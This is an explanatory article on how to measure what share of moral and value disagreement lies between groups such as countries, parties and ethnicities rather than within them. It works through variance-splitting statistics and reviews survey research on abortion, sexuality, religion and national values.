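# How Much Human Moral Disagreement Lies Between Groups Rather Than Within Them

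## What does it mean for disagreement to lie between or within groups?

People disagree about moral questions such as whether abortion is wrong, how obedient a child should be, and whether a comment on the internet is toxic or merely rude. Some of that disagreement lies between groups defined by country, ethnicity, religion, sex, class or politics, and the rest lies within them, among neighbours, members of one congregation or voters for one party. Researchers measure how much lies between and within groups using tools from statistics and, in one case, from genetics.

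In March 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 3,605 adults in the United States whether having an abortion is morally wrong, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. Evans and Corichi (2026), in *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?*, report that 51% of men and 44% of women called it wrong, as did 71% of Republicans and people who lean towards them and 24% of Democrats and their leaners. The averages differ far more between the parties than between the sexes. Individuals also differ within each group. For example, about half of men and more than a quarter of Republicans did not call abortion wrong.

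The gaps of 7 and 47 percentage points show how far apart the groups are. To find how much of the total disagreement they account for, we have to compare them with the spread of opinion among individuals.

### Splitting the variance

Statisticians usually measure spread by the variance: take each person's distance from the overall average, square it, and average the squares. That distance has two parts, one from the overall average to the average of the person's group, and one from there to the person's own answer. Squaring the sum also produces a cross term, but it comes to zero over the whole sample, because inside any group the distances above and below the group's average cancel. The result is an exact split:

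total variance = between-group variance + within-group variance

The between-group variance is the variance that would remain if everyone gave their group's average answer. The within-group variance is the spread of members around that average, including any measurement error, such as from a misread question. Dividing the between-group variance by the total variance gives the between-group share, usually expressed as a percentage. At 100%, members of each group all give the same answer, so all disagreement is between groups. At 0%, all groups have the same average, but their answers may still be distributed differently. For example, everyone in one group could choose the middle of the scale while another group splits evenly between the two ends.

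Eta squared (η²) is this share computed directly from the group averages in a sample:

η² = Σ n_g (m_g − m)² ÷ Σ (y_i − m)²

Here n_g is the number of people in group g, m_g is their average answer, m is the overall average and y_i is one person's answer. The top line sums over groups and the bottom line sums over people. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) is a practical guide to measures of this kind.

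Eta squared tends to overstate the share of variation that lies between groups, because sampling error moves every group average a little and the formula counts those chance movements as group differences. With k groups and N people in total, it averages about (k − 1)/(N − 1) even when the groups do not really differ. For fifty groups of twenty people each, that is about 5%.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) corrects for this. It rests on a model in which each answer is the sum of an overall average, a shift that belongs to the group, and a deviation that belongs to the person. The model treats the groups as a sample from a larger set, estimates how much the shifts vary and how much the personal deviations vary, and takes the ratio:

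ICC = variance of group shifts ÷ (variance of group shifts + variance of personal deviations)

This number is also the expected correlation between the answers of two randomly chosen members of the same group, which is why it is called the intraclass correlation. It suits data with many groups, such as dozens of countries.

### Yes/no questions

When answers fall into categories, disagreement can be defined as the chance that two people picked at random answer differently, which is a more intuitive starting point than variance. If a proportion p says yes and the rest say no, that chance is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.5 when opinion divides evenly. With more than two possible answers, it is one minus the sum of the squared proportions giving each answer.

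The fixation index (F_ST) compares this chance in the whole population with its average inside the groups, weighting each group by its size:

F_ST = (total disagreement − average disagreement within groups) ÷ total disagreement

Population geneticists devised the index, F_ST, to measure how far populations differ in their gene variants. In *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015) applied it to ethnic groups and their answers in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of attitudes. In *Breakdowns of social consensus* (2016), they explain its end points with an imaginary country of two peoples, the Amhara and the Oromo, and one question, whether children should be obedient. If two-thirds of each people say yes, F_ST is zero, and knowing that someone is Oromo doesn't help predict their answer. If all the Amhara say yes and all the Oromo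 say no, F_ST is one.

Real cases lie in between. Suppose 70% of one group and 50% of another, equally large, agree with some statement.

- Overall, 60% agree, so total disagreement is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.
- Inside the group at 70%, disagreement is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.
- Inside the group at 50%, it is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50.
- The average inside the groups is therefore 0.46.
- F_ST is (0.48 − 0.46) ÷ 0.48, or about 4%.

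Eta squared gives the same result. With yes scored as 1 and no as 0, the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the between-group variance is 0.1² = 0.01, and 0.01 ÷ 0.24 is again about 4%. The two results always match because disagreement on a yes/no question is always twice the variance.

A 20-point gap gives a share of only 4% because the share is roughly the square of the gap when two equal groups average close to 50% between them. By the same rule, a 10-point gap gives 1% and a 50-point gap gives 25%. On the abortion question, if one treats the groups as equal in size and counts every answer other than "morally wrong" as one category, the share is about 0.5% for men and women and about 22% for the parties. Two random Americans would disagree on the question about 50% of the time, and two random members of the same party about 39%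 of the time.

F_ST can understate the difference between groups when a question has more than two answers. Desmet and colleagues (2015) compare two imaginary societies, each with two equal-sized groups and four possible answers. In the first society, 90% of one group choose answer b and 10% choose a, and the other group has the reverse split. F_ST is 0.64. In the second society, one group splits evenly between a and b and the other evenly between c and d. These groups have no answer in common, yet F_ST is only 0.33 because there is so much disagreement within each group. Desmet and colleagues also computed an index based on the chi-squared statistic, which does not have this flaw. The two indices are identical for two-answer questions and had a correlation of 0.97 across the countries studied, so the flaw made little difference there.

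### Answers on a scale

When people answer on a scale, say from 1 to 10, researchers often report the gap between two groups as a standardised difference, d: the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, a typical distance from the average.) For two groups of equal size and equal spread, d converts directly into a between-group share. Measure everything in units of the within-group standard deviation, so that the within-group variance is 1. The group averages lie d apart, each of them d/2 from the overall average, and the between-group variance is (d/2)², or d²/4. The share is then

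(d²/4) ÷ (d²/4 + 1) = d² ÷ (d² + 4)

A difference of d = 0.5, which psychologists conventionally call medium, gives 0.25 ÷ 4.25, or about 6%. A difference of d = 1 gives 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

The overlap between the two distributions shows the same information visually. If both groups follow the bell-shaped normal curve, the curves cross halfway between the averages, d/2 from each. The shared region is the higher group's tail below that point plus the lower group's tail above it. Its area is 2Φ(−d/2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x. The overlap is about 80% for d = 0.5 and about 62% for d = 1.

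| Standardised difference (d) | Between-group share | Overlap | Chance that a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 92% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 80% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 69% | 71% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 62% | 76% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 32% | 92% |

Some textbooks give lower figures for the overlap. The statistician Jacob Cohen, after whom d is often named, gave 67% for d = 0.5. A 2017 post on R-bloggers, a statistical programming site, attributes the difference to what is being counted. The 80% figure is the proportion of people who fall in the shared region. Cohen's figure is the shared area divided by the total area the two curves cover, with the shared part counted once (0.80 ÷ 1.20). Both are correct, but Cohen's figure is not a proportion of people.

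*A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) compares trust in science among 2,202 Americans and 911 Yemenis in the World Values Survey. Yemenis reported more trust, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.51). The p value was below 0.0001, meaning that a gap this large would almost never arise by chance if the two populations had the same average. The two groups' distributions overlapped by 80%. If the groups were the same size, about 6% of the variance in trust would lie between them.

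Hanel and colleagues also tested how people read such results by showing 291 participants graphs of two invented groups and asking how similar the groups were, on a slider from 0 to 100. For d = 0.5, participants answered 78 on average when they saw overlapping curves and 65 when they saw a bar chart of the two averages. The researchers treat the overlap of 80% as the correct answer, which is questionable because "similar" has no fixed unit. Still, participants rated the same groups as less similar when the graph showed averages.

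### What a share depends on

The share of disagreement that lies between groups depends on the question, the sample, and how the sample is divided into groups, so no single share applies to Americans or to moral opinion in general.

The share of disagreement that lies between groups depends partly on the moral question. With the two American parties as the groups, again treated as equal in size, Pew's figures give a between-party share of about 22% for abortion, 7% for viewing pornography and under 1% for extramarital affairs, which 93% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats call wrong. The wording of the question also matters, even on the same subject. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, which covers a poll from May 2026, reports that Democrats were 55 percentage points more likely than Republicans to find abortion morally acceptable, which corresponds to a share of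 roughly 30%. Pew offered "not a moral issue" as a third answer. Part of the difference may also come from how the two organisations drew the groups, because Pew counted people who lean towards a party as its supporters, while Gallup reports independents separately.

The choice of groups can change the result much more than that. On the abortion question, the between-group share is 0.5% by sex and 22% by party. It is about 45% if one compares only White evangelical Protestants (78% say wrong) with atheists (11%), as two groups of equal size. That calculation is correct, but it leaves out most of the population, who are in the middle. Group sizes also matter. In the example of 70% and 50% agreement, the share was 4% because the groups were equal in size. If the group at 70% made up only a tenth of the population, the share would fall to 1.4%, although the gap would be the same.

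The share of moral disagreement that lies between countries also depends on which countries are sampled. *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports the percentage of people in each country who find homosexuality morally unacceptable, from 5% in Germany and Sweden to 96% in Nigeria. With the countries weighted equally, about 33% of the variation lies between them. Among the ten European countries in the survey, the share is about 8%. It also varies by issue, and for extramarital affairs it is only about 6% across all 25 countries.

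Such figures come from three kinds of data, which differ in all these respects. Value surveys ask samples of the public what they approve of or consider important, usually in general terms and often in many countries. Dilemma studies present people with invented cases, such as a driverless car that must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, and record which outcome they prefer. Annotation datasets collect ratings of texts from many people, called annotators, mostly to train or test software. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) draws on a dataset of 107,620 online comments that 17,280 annotators rated for toxicity.

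A share is also a ratio, so it can be large either because the groups' averages are far apart or because the members of each group differ little from one another. Among 60 countries, Hanel and colleagues found the widest gap in trust in science between India and Libya, with d = 1.6 and an overlap of 42%. By the formula above, the share would be about 39%. Yet both countries' averages, 6.05 and 8.92 on a ten-point scale, are on the trusting side. For this reason, Hanel and colleagues recommend reporting the absolute gap alongside any measure of overlap, and the same advice applies to shares.

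These figures do not show what causes the disagreement. Although 22% of the variation on abortion lies between the parties, party membership may not produce it. People may choose a party because of their views on abortion, or something else, such as religion, may shape both. Shares for different groupings also overlap. Splitting Americans into Christians and the religiously unaffiliated (59% and 23% say abortion is wrong) gives a share of about 13%, again assuming groups of equal size. This share cannot be added to the 22% for party, because Christians and the unaffiliated do not divide evenly between the parties.

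Statistical significance also doesn't indicate a large between-group share. A significance test measures whether a difference is bigger than chance would readily produce, and the result depends heavily on the number of people. Linacre notes in *Overlapping Normal Distributions* that with large samples any difference between averages will count as significant, and advises checking how much the distributions overlap before drawing conclusions. In a survey of 10,000 people in two equal groups, a between-group share of about 0.04% is enough to pass the usual 5% threshold.

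In their study of ethnic groups, Desmet and colleagues tested whether ethnicity helped to predict the answers to each question in each country, after accounting for age, sex, education and income. It did so significantly on 43% of questions on average, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Yet only 1–2% of the variation was between ethnic groups. Both results are possible because, with about 1,500 respondents per country on average, a test can detect differences that explain very little of the variation.

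### From the group to the person

A group average can be a poor description of the group's members. Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* is the standard warning about this. It compared correlations across places with correlations across people. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things go together. Sociologists of the time often had figures only for areas and used them to draw conclusions about individuals.

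Robinson used the 1930 United States census, which recorded race, birthplace and literacy. The percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents correlated at 0.946 across the nine divisions of the country and at 0.773 across the 48 states. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203. For immigrants, the correlation changed sign. Foreign-born individuals were somewhat more likely to be illiterate than natives, with a correlation of 0.118, but states with more foreign-born residents tended to have less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.526. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was high.

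The averages cannot settle the matter because they discard the necessary information. A state's figures show how many residents are foreign-born and how many are illiterate, and many different arrangements of individuals fit the same two totals. Robinson gives an equation that links the levels. Rearranged, it reads

r = η_X η_Y r_e + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_w

where r is the correlation across all individuals, r_e the correlation across group averages, r_w the average correlation inside groups, and η_X² and η_Y² the between-group shares of the two traits. The between-group share thus fixes how much the group-level pattern can count for. If 4% of the variation in each trait lies between groups, the correlation across averages enters with a weight of 0.04 and the correlation inside groups with a weight of 0.96.

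Later writers named the mistake the ecological fallacy, after an old use of "ecological" to describe data about areas. The term now covers any inference from a group's average to what one of its members thinks. Orlikowski and colleagues give the example that white annotators may on average be more likely to label African-American English as toxic, but this does not mean that each white annotator is more likely to do so.

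Inferring a person's view from their group is more reliable when more of the disagreement lies between groups. In the example of 70% and 50% agreement, no way of guessing individual answers beats guessing "yes" for everyone, which is right 60% of the time. Knowing a person's group therefore doesn't improve the guesses. On abortion, knowing a person's party raises the rate of correct guesses from about 52% to about 73%, while knowing their sex barely changes it.

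## How much do values differ between countries?

On most questions about values, differences between countries account for between 2% and 20% of the variation among individuals. The average share is higher for questions about sex (about 30%) and religion (about 25%). The studies behind these estimates used different samples and formulas, but much of the spread in their results comes from differences in the questions they asked. People in different countries largely agree on which abstract values matter most, but they disagree far more about whether abortion or homosexuality can be justified.

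### Abstract values

Psychologists usually treat values as abstract goals, such as freedom, wealth or obedience, that serve people as guiding principles. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz devised the most widely used model, which sorts them into ten types: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (which includes equality and protecting the environment), benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, measured how far countries differ in the priority people give to such values. They used three sets of data, each with its own way of asking:

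- the Schwartz Value Survey, in which people rate the importance of named values, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which people read short descriptions of someone and say how similar they are to that person, with representative samples totalling 42,359 people in 19 European countries
- the World Values Survey, with representative samples totalling 84,887 people in 62 countries.

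*Human values and value instantiations* (Hanel, 2016) summarizes the result as showing that country explained, on average, only 2–12% of the variance between individuals. Even at 12%, two people from the same country are not much more alike than two people picked from the whole sample. The average squared difference between them is 12% smaller.

Fischer and Schwartz also asked whether any values could count as a national culture, in the sense of a system of meanings that a country's people share. To qualify, people within a country must agree on the value, and countries must differ on it. Values to do with autonomy, competence and close relationships meet only the first condition, because people nearly everywhere rate them as important. Many other values fail because compatriots disagree about them. Only conformity values, such as obedience and self-discipline, looked like good candidates.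 Fischer and Schwartz concluded that the data refute strong claims that culture determines values. They also ruled out the possibility that differences in how people use rating scales explain the pattern.

There is no agreed share of variance between groups above which a trait counts as culturally determined. *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* uses personality as a benchmark, arguing that few people think culture determines traits such as how outgoing someone is. Among 144,857 workers from 31 language groups, language group accounted for 7–17% of the variance in values and 3–12% in personality traits. The shares for values were not significantly larger. The benchmark would be less useful if culture also shaped personality, but the comparison does show that values are not unusual in varying so little between language groups.

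These results seem at odds with everyday impressions. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which three-quarters of people in Ontario felt that Muslim immigrants had fundamentally different values from their own. Prejudice may partly explain this impression. It may also arise because people in different countries endorse the same abstract value but apply it to different behaviour.

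Hanel's thesis compares Turkey with the other countries in the European Social Survey, which covered about 56,700 people in 31 countries. Turkish respondents gave almost the same importance as other Europeans to equal treatment and equal opportunities (d = 0.05). They were much more likely to agree that a woman should be prepared to cut down on paid work for her family (d = 0.77) and that men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce (d = 1.24). If Turkey and the other countries were two groups of equal size, the difference between them would account for under 0.1% of the variation in answers about equality in general, 13% for women's paid work and 28% for men's right to jobs. In Turkey, people who put more weight on equality were slightly more likely to agree with both statements about women and men.

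Hanel picked Turkey because it was a likely place to find such a contrast, so the example shows that the contrast can occur but is little evidence of how often it does. The three-country study tested the idea more broadly. In it, 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, mostly students, were asked to list situations in which particular values matter. The typical answers differed between countries in several ways, but answers also varied a great deal within each country. In a second study, 677 participants could usually match an example to the right value, even when only people from another country had given it. People in the three countries therefore seem to understand the values similarly, though different examples come to mind.

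### Topics that divide countries

The broadest comparison of topics comes from Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*. They calculated an ICC for each of 243 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, with 87,882 people in 59 countries, then averaged the ICCs by topic. They recruited 20 graduates from English-speaking countries to sort the questions, and kept only the questions on which at least 60% of these judges agreed.

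| Topic | Average between-country share |
|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Migration | 17% |
| Economy | 13% |
| Science and technology | 9% |

Grouping the questions by the survey's own headings produces a similar order. On average, less than 10% of the variation lies between countries for questions on economic values, science and technology, membership of organisations and the qualities people want in children. The figure is 11% for trust and above 15% for religious values, social capital and views of other groups as neighbours. (The economic figure differs from the one in the table because the judges put a different set of questions under that topic.) Countries hardly differ on the importance of family, because people nearly everywhere consider it important. No topic had more than half of its variation between countries.

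The form of a question can lower its share, which matters for the qualities people want in children. The World Values Survey asks respondents to choose up to five qualities from a list, so each quality becomes a yes/no answer, and a yes/no answer discards information about how strongly people feel. Suppose that strength of feeling follows a bell curve and that half of all respondents choose a given quality. An ICC of ρ in the underlying feeling then becomes

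observed ICC = (2/π) × arcsin(ρ)

An underlying 15% would appear as 9.6%. But the form of the question cannot be the whole explanation. The survey also asks people to pick from a list the groups they would not want as neighbours, and countries differ a good deal in their answers.

As one of several checks on their results, Palikot and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method called within-and-between analysis, which divides the square root of the between-group share by the square root of the within-group share. By convention, group differences dominate when this ratio is above 1.73, and individual differences dominate when it is below 0.58. These limits correspond to between-group shares of 75% and 25%. On average, sexuality and religion fall just inside the range between these limits, and the other topics in the table fall below it, where individual differences dominate. The two methods'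 results correlated at 0.98, but close agreement was almost guaranteed because both are calculated from the same two variances.

The researchers also grouped people by 7 cultural zones, 791 regions, or 3,524 towns and villages instead of by country. The ranking of questions barely changed, with correlations above 0.92. Some of this agreement is inevitable, because any difference between two countries is also a difference between their regions and towns. Still, the result counters one objection to such studies, that national borders are arbitrary and other boundaries would give different results.

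Changing the set of countries had a much larger effect. Palikot and colleagues added the European Values Study, which brought the total to 147,260 people in 88 countries but left only 139 comparable questions. The new results correlated at only 0.60 with those from the smaller set of countries. Most of the added countries are Western. The order of topics in the table therefore applies to this set of countries, and it would be noticeably different for a more European set.

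It is unclear why some topics divide countries more than others. Palikot and colleagues suggest three explanations, which they formed after seeing the results. First, older parts of human life, such as religion, have had more time to diverge than views on science. Second, religion depends on many local conditions, from population density to disease, so it may vary more than attitudes with fewer causes. Third, evolution may leave little room for variation in some matters. Children cannot survive without care, so people value family everywhere, though the roles of family members can differ. None of these explanations fits every topic. The first, for example, does not explain why people in different countries want similar things from children, which is an old concern.

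The third explanation also shows how much the results depend on the wording of the questions. Palikot and colleagues note that most people in every country would probably say yes if asked whether they want a fulfilling sex life. The World Values Survey's questions are instead about disputed conduct, so "sexuality" in the table means sexual morality.

Smaller studies also find that religion is among the things that differ most between countries. Saucier and colleagues (2015) studied 18 psychological variables in 27 countries, and country accounted for 7–34% of individual differences, according to Hanel's thesis. Palikot and colleagues report that the largest differences were in religiosity, everyday rules of behaviour, family roles and living arrangements, and ethnocentrism. Values, which cross-cultural psychologists study much more often, differed less. Most of the participants were students,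 who may resemble one another across countries more than the general public does.

### Moral commitment and generosity

The World Values Survey asks mostly what people approve of. Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality*, used four measures of how strongly people commit themselves to morality, in a survey of 50,396 people in 67 countries:

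- moral identity, or how central being moral is to a person's idea of themselves
- morality-as-cooperation, or how important the person considers seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping relatives, returning favours and dividing resources
- the moral circle, or how wide a range of people and other beings the person thinks deserve moral concern
- intended donations, or how much the person would give to a national and an international charity out of one day's median income in their country.

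Only 28 of the 67 national samples were representative of their country's population by age and gender, so Elbæk and colleagues ran each analysis twice.

| Measure | ICC, all 67 countries | ICC, 28 representative samples |
|---|---|---|
| Moral identity | 12% | 8% |
| Morality-as-cooperation | 10% | 7% |
| Moral circle | 4% | 4% |
| Intended donations | 11% | 11% |

The shares for moral identity and cooperation fall by about a third in the representative samples, while those for the moral circle and donations hardly change. One possible reason for the fall is that unrepresentative samples consist of different kinds of people in different countries, for example students in one and older internet users in another, which would make differences between those kinds of people look like differences between countries. Another is that the 28 countries may be more alike than the full set of 67. These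 figures are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

These ICCs come from models that adjust for each person's age, gender and perceived social standing, and for income inequality in each country. They therefore leave out any difference between countries that inequality can explain, and the raw shares could be somewhat higher. Across all 67 countries, the four factors together accounted for only 1–4% of the variation, so the adjustment cannot have lowered those shares by much. In the representative samples, they accounted for about 8% of the variation in moral identity. The raw share for that measure could therefore be well above the 8% in the table, and part of its apparent fall may come from the adjustment. Even so, country matters much less for these measures than for sexual morality. People differ greatly in how moral they consider themselves or how much they would give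 to charity, but most of that variation is within countries.

### Why published estimates run from 2% to 36%

Palikot and colleagues open their paper with two estimates of culture's influence. One is 2%, from Gerhart and Fang (2005), and the other is up to 36%, from Akaliyski and colleagues (2021), but the two studies measured different things.

Gerhart and Fang reanalysed the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's survey of IBM employees, which started much of the modern research on national culture. They found that country explained 1–7% of the variance in answers to the questions Hofstede had used to measure values, according to *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016). Hofstede himself had put the figure at 4.2%. These figures are for single questions about work, each of which measures a value only roughly. The respondents also all worked for the same company,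 which had selected and trained them, so differences between countries may have been smaller than in the general public.

Akaliyski and colleagues used the World Values Survey, which samples the general public. They argued that nations are meaningful units of culture because averaging over many people removes individual quirks and leaves a common tendency. The 36% is an upper limit for certain areas of life and is not far above the 31% that Palikot and colleagues found for the average question on sexuality, so the two ends of the range are compatible. The low figure describes typical answers about work from employees of one firm, while the high one describes the most divisive subjects among whole populations.

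In their own analysis, Taras and colleagues combined 558 studies that had used Hofstede's framework or similar questionnaires. The framework has four dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power as normal), individualism, masculinity (a priority on competition and achievement over care and solidarity) and uncertainty avoidance (unease with unclear or unpredictable situations). On each dimension, 16–21% of the variance lay between the 32 countries and regions, which is surprisingly high given that Hofstede studied the same work values. Taras and colleagues still concluded that country is a poor stand-in for culture, since about four-fifths of the variance lay within countries.

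Their method probably explains why the share is so much higher than the 1–7% from Hofstede's data. Each data point in the combined data is the average of a whole sample, such as a group of Chinese students or Brazilian managers, and averaging removes most of the differences among the people in a sample.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 4% of the variation in a value lies between countries, 16% between different samples from the same country and 80% among individuals within a sample. For individuals, the between-country share is 4%. Now replace the individuals by the averages of samples of 100 people. Averaging divides the individual part by 100, from 80 to 0.8, and leaves the other parts as they were. The between-country share becomes

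4 ÷ (4 + 16 + 0.8) = 19%

Taras and colleagues' estimate that about 80% of the variation lies within countries describes variation among samples. Among individuals, the share within countries is probably well above 80%. But samples from one country also differ in survey year and questionnaire wording, which adds to the measured variation within countries.

Taras and colleagues also grouped the same samples by other characteristics. Occupation, divided into only seven categories, explained about half of the variance in power distance and more of the variance in individualism than country did. It explained less of the variance in masculinity than country did (12.8% versus 18.5%). Education and decade of birth explained nearly as much as country on some dimensions, while age and sex explained very little. Several national conditions also explained more than country did. Economic freedom and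 long-term unemployment each explained almost half of the variance in power distance. Taras and colleagues suggest from such results that a lawyer in Manhattan may have more similar work values to a lawyer in Shanghai than to a construction worker a few blocks away.

The evidence for that suggestion is weaker than the percentages imply, because sample averages cannot show how similar individuals are. Inferring individual similarity from group averages is known as the ecological fallacy. The test of sex differences was also bound to find little. Many samples were mixed, and a sample counted as "mostly male" if more than 65% of its members were men, so averaging within samples would have removed most of any difference between men and women.

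The results for national conditions have a different problem. Economic freedom is a property of a country in a given year, so sorting samples by economic freedom puts countries into a few larger groups. If all the data came from one year, this grouping could not explain more of the variance than country does. The higher shares must therefore come from change over time, from differences in which studies had data for each indicator, or from pooling some countries into regions. Power distance fell worldwide over the period, so change over time is probably part of the explanation.

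Data on individuals suggest the opposite. Hanel and colleagues used the sixth wave of the World Values Survey to compare groups on 22 variables, including values, moral attitudes and trust. For each pair of groups, they calculated how much the distributions of answers overlapped. The overlap averaged 84% between countries, about 90% between religious denominations, 96% between income groups, between educational levels and between age groups, and 97% between men and women. Countries thus differed more than any of the other groupings. A parallel analysis of 29 European countries gave similar results.

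This does not entirely refute Taras and colleagues, because Hanel and colleagues did not look at occupation, and the survey records income relative to other people in the same country. A rich Nigerian and a rich Swede therefore fall in the same income group, and any effect of the difference in wealth between their countries counts as an effect of country. But for the groupings that both studies cover, the individual data are the better guide, and in those data education and age divide people less than country does.

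### Distances between pairs of countries

*Beyond Western, Educated, Industrial, Rich, and Democratic (WEIRD) Psychology* (Muthukrishna and colleagues, 2020) measures the cultural distance between two countries at a time. This shows which countries differ, which a single between-country share for dozens of countries cannot do. The paper treats each pair of countries as a population with two groups, calculates F_ST for each question in the World Values Survey, and averages the results. It then fixes one country in the pair to produce a scale of distance from the United States and another of distance from China.

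The Pew percentages on homosexuality show how widely pairs can differ on one question. Germany and Sweden, where 5% of people call homosexuality morally unacceptable, are at distance zero. For Germany and Nigeria, where 96% do, the calculation is:

- In the two countries together, 50.5% say unacceptable, so total disagreement is 2 × 0.505 × 0.495 = 0.50.
- Disagreement is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 in Germany and 2 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.077 in Nigeria, an average of 0.086.
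- F_ST is (0.50 − 0.086) ÷ 0.50, or about 83%.

That is far more than the 33% for all 25 countries together, because most pairs are much closer than Germany and Nigeria.

When the between-country shares of variance are small, the share for a typical pair of countries is about half the share for the whole set. If two countries are picked at random, the squared gap between their averages is, on average, about twice the variance of all the country averages. For two groups of equal size, the between-group variance is a quarter of the squared gap, so for a random pair it averages about half the between-country variance of the whole set. A topic with a 15% share across all countries has a share of about 8% for a typical pair.

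This relation lets us compare the overlaps of Hanel and colleagues with the ICCs of Palikot and colleagues. Hanel and colleagues found an average overlap of 84% between two countries, based on an average standardised difference of 0.39. If the country averages themselves follow a bell curve, about 11% of the variation lies between the 60 countries, well within the range that other studies report. For attitudes to personal and sexual behaviour, the most divisive of the 22 variables, the average overlap was 71%. The same conversion gives a share of about 30%, almost exactly what Palikot and colleagues found for sexuality in the following wave of the survey. The numbers in the two papers agree, although Hanel and colleagues present theirs as evidence of similarity and Palikot and colleagues present theirs as evidence of strong cultural variation.

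Some pairs of countries differ far more than the average pair. On a scale from 1 to 10 for whether behaviour such as abortion and homosexuality can be justified, the average was 1.6 in Pakistan and 6.7 in the Netherlands. The two distributions overlapped by 6%, which corresponds to a between-group share of nearly 80% for this pair. On violence, including whether a man may beat his wife, Rwanda and Sweden overlapped by 28%, a share of a little over 50%. Even so, the average Rwandan answer was 4.5, on the side of the scale that rejects such violence. Two groups overlapped by less than half and had medians more than half the scale apart in only 0.66% of all comparisons, and those groups were always countries.

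The distance measured by Muthukrishna and colleagues is an average over survey questions, so it depends on which questions the survey contains. If the World Values Survey had more questions about religion and fewer about science, most countries would be further apart. Two countries can also be equally far from the United States but very far from each other, so a scale centred on one country is a poor guide to how the others differ among themselves.

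### Are countries growing apart?

People travel, migrate and study abroad more than they used to, communication across borders costs almost nothing, and music and films reach a worldwide audience. Taras and colleagues cite theories of cultural convergence, which predict that such trends will make differences between countries fade.

Surveys over the last four decades show that countries have grown further apart on some of the most contested values. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, compared answers to the World Values Survey from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. According to Palikot and colleagues' summary, values that emphasise tolerance and self-expression diverged, particularly between high-income Western countries and the rest of the world. Over the same period, countries in the same part of the world became more similar. Travel and communication may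 therefore be making nearby countries' values more similar, as predicted.

Divergence of this kind can raise the between-country share quickly. Suppose that 30% of people in one country and 20% in another accept some behaviour. If the countries are the same size, the share is 1.3%. If both then become more tolerant but at different speeds, so that acceptance reaches 80% in the first and 30% in the second, the share rises to 25%.

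But a rising share doesn't always mean that averages have moved apart. If 40% of people in one country and 60% in another accept something, the share is 4%. If acceptance falls to 5% and 25%, the gap is still 20 percentage points, but the share is about 8%, because people within each country now agree more. Anyone who claims that countries have diverged should therefore specify whether they mean the gap between the averages or the share of the variation. Jackson and Medvedev's result is about differences between national values and doesn't by itself show how disagreement within countries has changed.

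Everyday norms are a useful comparison because they concern conduct that few people have strong political views about. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson et al., 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies on 150 norms, each about how appropriate a behaviour is in a particular situation. Societies that put more moral weight on care and liberty, and less on purity, tended to be more permissive, especially about behaviour that people consider vulgar, but stricter about behaviour with bad consequences for others. A comparison with data from about twenty years earlier showed that norms had become more permissive overall worldwide, but stricter for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour.

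Countries can all shift in the same direction without becoming more alike. If every country's average rises by the same amount and the spread within countries stays the same, the gaps between countries don't change, and neither do the shares of variation between and within them. To tell whether countries converged, we would need to know whether the strictest societies changed faster or slower than the others. The shift in everyday norms is therefore compatible with the divergence that Jackson and Medvedev found, because the countries already furthest along could have moved fastest.

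Past divergence also does not show that countries will keep growing apart. The gap will narrow if tolerance nears its ceiling in Western countries while it continues to rise elsewhere. It could also narrow if Western opinion becomes less tolerant. In the United States, Gallup's May 2026 poll found that moral acceptance of several behaviours had fallen.

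## How much do values differ between groups inside a country?

Ethnic groups in the same country differ little in their average values. On a typical survey question, only about 1% of the variation lies between them, far less than between countries. Age, sex, education and income also explain little. Religion seems to explain more, and political identity more still, but we should expect political identity to explain a large share because people choose their politics partly based on their values.

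### Ethnicity

Economists and political scientists have often assumed that people agree within ethnic groups and disagree across them. If that were true, researchers could use a country's ethnic diversity as a proxy for the diversity of its values. Desmet and colleagues tested the assumption with interviews from 1981 to 2008 in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They kept all 808 questions about norms, values or attitudes that made sense in more than one country. Splitting those with unordered answers into yes/no questions raised the number to 941, and the average country had data on 294.

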